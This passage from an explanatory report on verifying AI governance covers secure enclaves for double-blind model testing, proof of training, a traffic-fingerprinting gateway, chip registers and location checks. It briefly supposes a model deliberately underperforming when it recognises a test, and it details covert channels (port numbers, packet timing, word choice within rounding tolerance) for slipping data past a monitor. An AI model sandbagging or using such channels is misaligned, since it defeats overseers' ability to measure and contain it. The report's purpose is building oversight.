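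| Certainty | High for each attested answer if the hardware is sound | Very high for each proved answer | Statistical; likely to miss rare falsification |
| Whom or what to trust | The manufacturer, the software and whoever controls the building | The mathematics and the proof software | The operator and the completeness of the log |

TEEs are the most practical choice for attesting every answer from a large model. A regulator that distrusted the hardware could also have an independent operator rerun a small sample of the answers, which might expose a developer that had forged attestations for a different model. None of these methods can find a model that the developer runs in secret on other machines, because that would require monitoring whole data centres.

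### Tests inside secure hardware

TEEs can also protect the tester's secrets, especially test questions, which might otherwise leak into the developer's training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. In what they call a double-blind evaluation, the developer puts its model into a TEE, the tester puts in its questions, and neither can see what the other supplied.

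*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this approach by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute. They ran GPT-2, a small, old model, on five rows of a biology dataset inside an H100 chip. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Participants spent most of that time agreeing on the computation and approving it, while moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds. Both the model and the data were public, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes, so the trial put no real secrets at risk.

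In a pilot announced in August 2026, Google DeepMind let outside groups test a model without revealing the model to them or their prompts to the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the pilot to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a trusted execution environment (TEE) on one H100 GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. These covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

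In such a test, each side may also have secret code, and neither wants to approve unseen code that could copy its data out of the TEE. OpenMined's software lets a company black out part of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding lists of numbers.

Google could not fully use this system because rewriting Gemini's software to run only on open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the TEE's operating system and get the same hash, because Google's build process uses private keys. Google also owned the cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

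Google therefore made the model, ran the computers and helped to verify the evidence. The pilot protects well against test questions accidentally leaking into training data, but it would be less convincing to a regulator who suspected Google of cheating. The paper acknowledges these weaknesses, although it was written by people from Google and its partners in the pilot.

Schnabl and colleagues measured the slowdown more carefully by running a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in a TEE on an ordinary processor, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 2.04 on a similar machine without a TEE and 202 on a GPU, so most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, not from the TEE. Running it in the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test,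 while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, so a regulator should not treat a result for one as a result for the other.

Newer GPUs with built-in TEEs avoid most of this overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares speeds on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, models generated text about 1–3% more slowly with good settings and 30–40% more slowly with poor ones. Training on eight GPUs took 10–13% longer because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not test whether the protection was secure.

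The protection slows a model more when auditors look inside it. Pour Demain, a policy organisation in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. The protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%, and the slowdown rose to 33.4% with a tool that records the model's internal activity. These figures come from *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post from Tinfoil, whose platform Pour Demain used.

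Most of the difference comes from how the computer sends work to the GPU. Normally the computer records the instructions for producing a token and replays the recording with a single command. The auditing tool has to copy data after each layer of the model, so the computer instead sends hundreds of separate commands, each over an encrypted link. In Asad and Grunseid's measurements, encryption raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 millionths of a second. Software that sent separate commands only for the layers an auditor wanted to examine could avoid part of this delay.

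A slowdown of a third is acceptable for an audit that lasts a few days. But an auditor who can record unlimited internal data might learn enough to expose the developer's trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard set of measurements for auditors and a filter on everything that leaves the TEE. According to the paper, the secure hardware is ready for this, but the measuring tools still need to be built and tested.

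### How ready are these methods?

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 methods for governing AI in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale. The best rating, "currently deployable", means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" methods need about two or three more years of work, and those that require research need five to ten. Methods with the lowest rating, "speculative", exist only as academic ideas.

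When company documents and academic papers disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. If the papers did not discuss attempts to defeat a method, he assumed someone would try. His ratings are therefore stricter than a list of products would be. But his count of 15 methods with commercial building blocks covers available technology, not complete systems that a regulator could rely on. The Google DeepMind pilot, for example, used commercial hardware but still left a gap in the verification.

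Ansari rated each method against opponents with three levels of capability in four roles: the developer, the company or government that runs the model, the user, and someone who modifies it. He rated none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model. Such a state controls the buildings where the model runs and may be able to put pressure on chip manufacturers, two threats that ANSSI says TEEs are not designed to resist. The state would find a zero-knowledge proof much harder to forge, but it could prove that it ran an approved model on some computers and run a different one elsewhere.

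To check the ratings, a second person independently rated seven randomly chosen methods. The two raters agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, both of which were verification methods.

Ansari reports the result as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed 71% of the time, and his figures imply that they would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.53, which is moderate. A version that penalises small disagreements less than large ones gives 0.74, which is usually considered substantial. Ansari warns against reading much into either figure, since one more disagreement among the seven methods would change both considerably.

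### A valid proof of the wrong test

Even if the regulator could trust the hardware and the mathematics completely, it would learn only that a stated computation took place. A developer could attest to a perfect score on a test too easy to reveal anything dangerous, then mislead the public by presenting that genuine score as proof of safety.

A regulator also has to decide what counts as the same model. A developer could serve the same weights it tested but give the model new instructions, remove a filter or connect it to the internet. These changes can make a model much more dangerous without altering the hash of its weights. An attestation can also cover the instructions, filters and tools, but only if the regulator asks for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation cannot settle every safety claim, because risk also depends on the surrounding software, the hardware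 and the company's decisions.

Secrecy can make a bad test harder to notice. The developer is often well placed to spot a wrong answer key or a misleading instruction, but in a double-blind test it never sees the questions. A TEE would have run the faulty prompt in AISI's July 2026 hacking test exactly as written. Before loading the questions, testers could have an independent expert review them in confidence.

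A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help if a model tried to change its own weights or test environment, because the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop. But a model that can make a dangerous pathogen and answers "I don't know" has not changed any software, so the hashes would match and the TEE would sign the result.

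## Monitoring chips and data centres

A developer could attest every answer it gives its customers and still train a second model on machines it never mentioned. To rule this out, a regulator has to know whether the declared computations were what the developer says they were, and whether any computing went undeclared. An outsider can check declared work by repeating it from the records it leaves, but undeclared work may leave only physical traces, such as chips, buildings and electricity use.

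### Repeating parts of a training run

Suppose a provider notifies the EU that it trained a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips. A method called proof of training could check that the run took place as described:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and lists the data it has used since the previous snapshot.
2. It hashes each snapshot and list and sends the hashes to the verifier at once, so it cannot rewrite the history later.
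3. After training, the verifier picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
4. A trusted facility loads the snapshot from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training on the listed data, and checks that it arrives at the next snapshot.

If the developer saves a snapshot every hour, the run has 2,160 intervals. A verifier who repeats 30 of them has about a 96% chance of catching a developer that falsified a tenth of the run. But those 30 hours of training used 20,000 chips, so a facility with 2,000 chips would need 12.5 days to repeat them. If the developer saved a snapshot every six minutes, the facility could repeat 30 intervals in 30 hours, but the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

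The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) credits the idea to Jia and colleagues. It also describes a version by Shavit in which software on the chips saves and hashes the snapshots itself, and inspectors check the logs of a sample of chips. This could also expose undeclared training, because an inspector might find snapshots on a chip that belong to no declared run.

The method is not ready for regulators to use. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, as when an operator repeats a model's answers. According to Ansari, Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for whole training runs and suggests a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, but leaves a secure and efficient procedure to future work.

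### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world, because a hidden computation is of little use if its result cannot leave the building. A "secure gateway device" hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the verifier receives only the hashes.

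The verifier can later choose a hash and require the developer to send the data behind it to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that it produces exactly the same traffic, without showing the verifier the data. If declared work accounts for nearly all the cluster's time, little time is left for undeclared work. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported one record in 1,000.

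Hashing the contents is not enough, because a sender can hide a message in other parts of the traffic. Each internet connection has a port number, for example, which the sender can often choose freely. By using port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1, a sender making 1,000 connections a second can transmit about 10 megabytes a day. The gaps between packets can also carry a message. The device therefore overwrites the fields a sender can choose freely with random values and sends packets on a fixed schedule.

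The developer would not trust a device the verifier built, since it might leak trade secrets, and the verifier would not trust one the developer built. The design lets each side check the parts it doesn't control.

| Part | What it does | How the two sides check it |
|---|---|---|
| Two random number generators, one from each side | Supply the values that replace the free fields | Each side commits to its numbers before seeing the other's |
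| Warden | Overwrites the free fields and sends packets on schedule | Both sides see its output and compare it with the agreed numbers |
| Hash processor | Hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier | The developer receives a copy and recalculates the hashes |
| Timer on the line that carries the hashes, run by the developer | Stops the hash processor from signalling to the verifier through timing | The verifier checks that the hashes come out unchanged |

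The device makes each random number by combining one number from the developer with one from the verifier, so neither has to trust the other. If the developer has committed to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the device compares them digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Neither side can steer the result because neither knew the other's number when it chose its own.

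Both sides watch the device through passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and send a copy down a second fibre. A splitter has no processor or software to corrupt. Optical isolators stop the developer from sending anything back up its copy of the line to interfere with the verifier's copy.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second. In the worst case, with each token in its own packet, the developer would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data a year and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. The developer's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing many packets together would reduce the number of hashes the verifier has to store. It would also protect secrets, because a verifier could work out a token that was hashed on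 its own by trying all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary.

Nobody has built the device yet. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. The estimate that the design can scale is therefore based on equipment that already does similar jobs. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and Germany's stock exchange uses programmable network taps to record the time of every trade. A demonstration would cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, according to the paper.

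The largest unsolved problem is that a developer could hide data in the model's answers. The facility that repeats the computation has to allow for rounding differences, so it accepts either of two almost equally likely words. A dishonest developer could choose between them deliberately, using one for 0 and the other for 1. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that always calculates in the same order could prevent most of this leakage, if the developer also recorded every setting needed for an exact rerun.

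A developer could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, too few to steal a model but enough to report the result of a secret experiment. The design also does not limit messages hidden in incoming traffic. Someone still has to guard the building, because an employee could carry out a disk, or a hidden transmitter could send data by radio or over the power lines.

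Even with these weaknesses, the gateway could help regulators monitor AI that a company uses only internally. Staff outside the data centre would have to send their requests through it, so a quarterly report that left out a heavily used internal model would conflict with the hashes. But the gateway can monitor only the clusters it is attached to, so it cannot reveal whether the developer has another one elsewhere.

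### Guarantee processors

A different approach, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would place a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a shared tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor would have access to all the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. It could count the chip's operations, record hashes of the training data, and produce evidence that certain operations did not take place. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

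Ansari quotes FlexHEG's designers, who are confident that some version is feasible but say that early ones may have to compromise on security. He also cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A cheaper option is to use the counters that chips already have. NVIDIA's H100 tracks operations, memory use and power consumption, mainly to help engineers find faults. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a dishonest owner, who can access them through the chip's firmware. They might be good enough for a domestic regulator monitoring a cooperative company.

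### Looking for undeclared computing

Large training runs need advanced chips, which fewer than two dozen factories could make in 2023. Governments could therefore keep a register of each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction. If the register showed that a company owned 60,000 chips but the company's declarations accounted for only 45,000, a regulator could ask how the other 15,000 were being used.

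A developer can also rent chips, so cloud companies would have to check who their customers are, much as banks do. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer can evade this by splitting the work, which cloud companies would notice only if they shared records. One analysis found that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

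Software can also guess what customers are doing from their power use and network traffic. In one test, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software classified both kinds of job with 95% accuracy, it would flag nine or ten real runs and about 50 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work.

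Investigators can use electricity records and satellites to look for undeclared data centres. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the 20,000-chip cluster would draw 28 megawatts continuously for three months. Infrared images can show the heat a data centre gives off. Neither kind of evidence can distinguish AI from weather forecasting or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would be wrong.

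Inspectors can determine which chips the building contains by comparing their serial numbers with the register. This needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff, so satellite and power data are most useful for choosing which buildings to visit. Even good inspectors may miss a training run with no central site. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and in one such run the computers exchanged data only every 38 minutes.

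### Locating a chip by signal delay

A register of chips is only useful if its recorded locations are correct. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

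Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because slow equipment and indirect routes add time. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot make it look nearer, since that would require a faster signal. Timing replies to several servers gives a circle around each one, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

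An export inspector can establish that a chip is outside a restricted country without knowing its exact address. If, for example, the country's nearest border is 2,000 kilometres from the server, any reply within 20 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside that country. A slower reply is inconclusive by itself, but if a chip never replies quickly enough, the inspector has a reason to visit.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a determined smuggler might use them to send data faster than fibre allows. A regulator could base the time limit on this higher speed, which would cut it from 20 milliseconds to about 13. But chips that are where their owners say they are would then fail more often, perhaps more than half the time, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one example, data sent from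 Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of about 7,500.

Some systems correct for these detours to locate a chip more precisely, but a smuggler can exploit the correction by renting a private fibre line. The line avoids the usual detours, so the chip looks nearer than it is. A limit based only on the speed of the signal is less precise but doesn't have this problem. No version works well near a border. IAPS gives the example of Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 kilometres apart.

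Someone with physical access to a smuggled chip might also extract its secret key and put it in an ordinary computer in a permitted country, which would then respond to location checks in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a key, but this has so far been tested only on a small scale.

The method is cheap for this industry. IAPS estimated that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that NVIDIA would only need to update its chips' firmware. In the version described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls,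 would periodically ask exporters or chip owners to run the test.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The US Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that on 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

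The Chip Security Act may not lead to signal timing. The version that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) explains. The bill gave the Commerce Department a year to issue its requirements and let the department accept periodic audits at the customer's site instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived and bring them back afterwards.

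The March version also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring exporters to report chips that move without approval or change hands. As with AI incidents, exporters can report only what they notice, and a location check would help them notice these cases.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

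NVIDIA's conduct supports Foster's account. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors the health of customers' chips. The software can also estimate a chip's location from how long communication with NVIDIA's servers takes, as TechInformed explained. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits.

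The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, enough for five clusters the size of the one in the example. NVIDIA has not given a starting date, listed the chip models or said what happens to customers that refuse, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The signed evidence works only on NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips. BIS would also be relying on a company that profits from the sales it is checking, which is a reason for the government to run some landmark servers itself.

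A location check can't show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a data centre can also need a licence if it starts serving such a customer with chips it already has. An operator can comply only if it knows who its customers are and who owns them.

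### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods in April 2026. The table gives the main ones.

| Rating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; power monitoring to find large sites; analysis of trade data; inspections; export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks; chip registers; location checks by software |
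| Requires research and development | Secure operation counters on chips; proof of training; guarantee processors; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with cryptographic approval from several parties; chips with built-in limits on how many can work together |

NVIDIA's software has since moved location checks closer to the top category, although it is not the independent network of servers that researchers had in mind. The survey predates the gateway, but under the survey's criteria, a plausible design without a working prototype would need research and development.

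### Security, privacy, sales and smaller models

NVIDIA has campaigned against location requirements under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that the bill, by its own terms, does not require kill switches or features that disable a chip outside a permitted area, and that timing a signal gives nobody hidden access to the chip. This reply is good for location checks, though any new firmware can contain mistakes, but weaker for guarantee processors, because some proposals would let governments use them to shut chips down. Countries that import their chips may refuse to give a foreign government that power over their economies.

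Owners of guarantee processors might also attack them. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as defeating it costs a company more than complying and a government that breaks into its own chips leaves traces that inspectors can find. Even a powerful state would struggle to open thousands of chips one at a time. It could do more damage by planting a flaw in every chip at the factory.

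Monitoring also collects information about people and businesses that have done nothing wrong. A government could use a chip register to see which companies are expanding, and an oppressive one could use it to decide who gets to build AI. Customer checks could expose confidential projects. Some designs limit the information collected. The gateway gives the verifier only hashes, and a cloud company can count chip-hours without reading a customer's data. But checks weakened to protect privacy are easier to evade.

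Chipmakers fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told Congress that reliable checks could instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. The three companies develop location technology and would benefit from the law. Their argument is plausible for countries that the United States might otherwise refuse to supply, but less so for customers who can already buy freely. If enough customers left, rival chipmakers outside American control would grow, and the register would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

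The hardest objection to answer is that capable models may need fewer chips. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 3,200 chips for 90 days. If better methods produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, 320 chips would be enough, which would be hard to detect by satellite or from power bills. Defenders of chip monitoring can reply, as they do for compute thresholds, that the most capable models will probably still need the most computing, and that serving millions of users takes many chips however little computing the training took. Chip monitoring could then still cover the most capable systems, but it could not cover a small group that wants to copy a dangerous model from the year before.

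### Which declarations this evidence could check

If the provider in the earlier example told the EU that it had trained for 13 days instead of 90, billing records from a cloud company or electricity records from the grid would expose this. These records are less useful when the total compute is close to the legal threshold, because the total also depends on how much of the chips' capacity was used. Proof of training could give a much more accurate figure, because the verifier could count the operations in each training interval it repeated.

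In an export declaration, a company states where its chips are going and who will use them. Regulators can use signal timing to check the country, and an inspector can confirm the building. The user is harder to verify, especially if the buyer rents the chips out, so regulators need to compare the exporter's declaration with the data centre's customer records.

A treaty between the United States and China to limit training would demand the most from monitoring, because each country would have to declare its data centres, chips and large runs to a rival that expected it to cheat. Satellites and inspectors could already check the list of data centres, but Ansari found that the methods most needed under a treaty to check what happens inside them are among the least developed. Guarantee processors would also require new chips, whereas engineers could add gateways to existing data centres. If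 the two countries signed a treaty before the early 2030s, they would therefore probably have to rely on gateways, guards and unannounced inspections.
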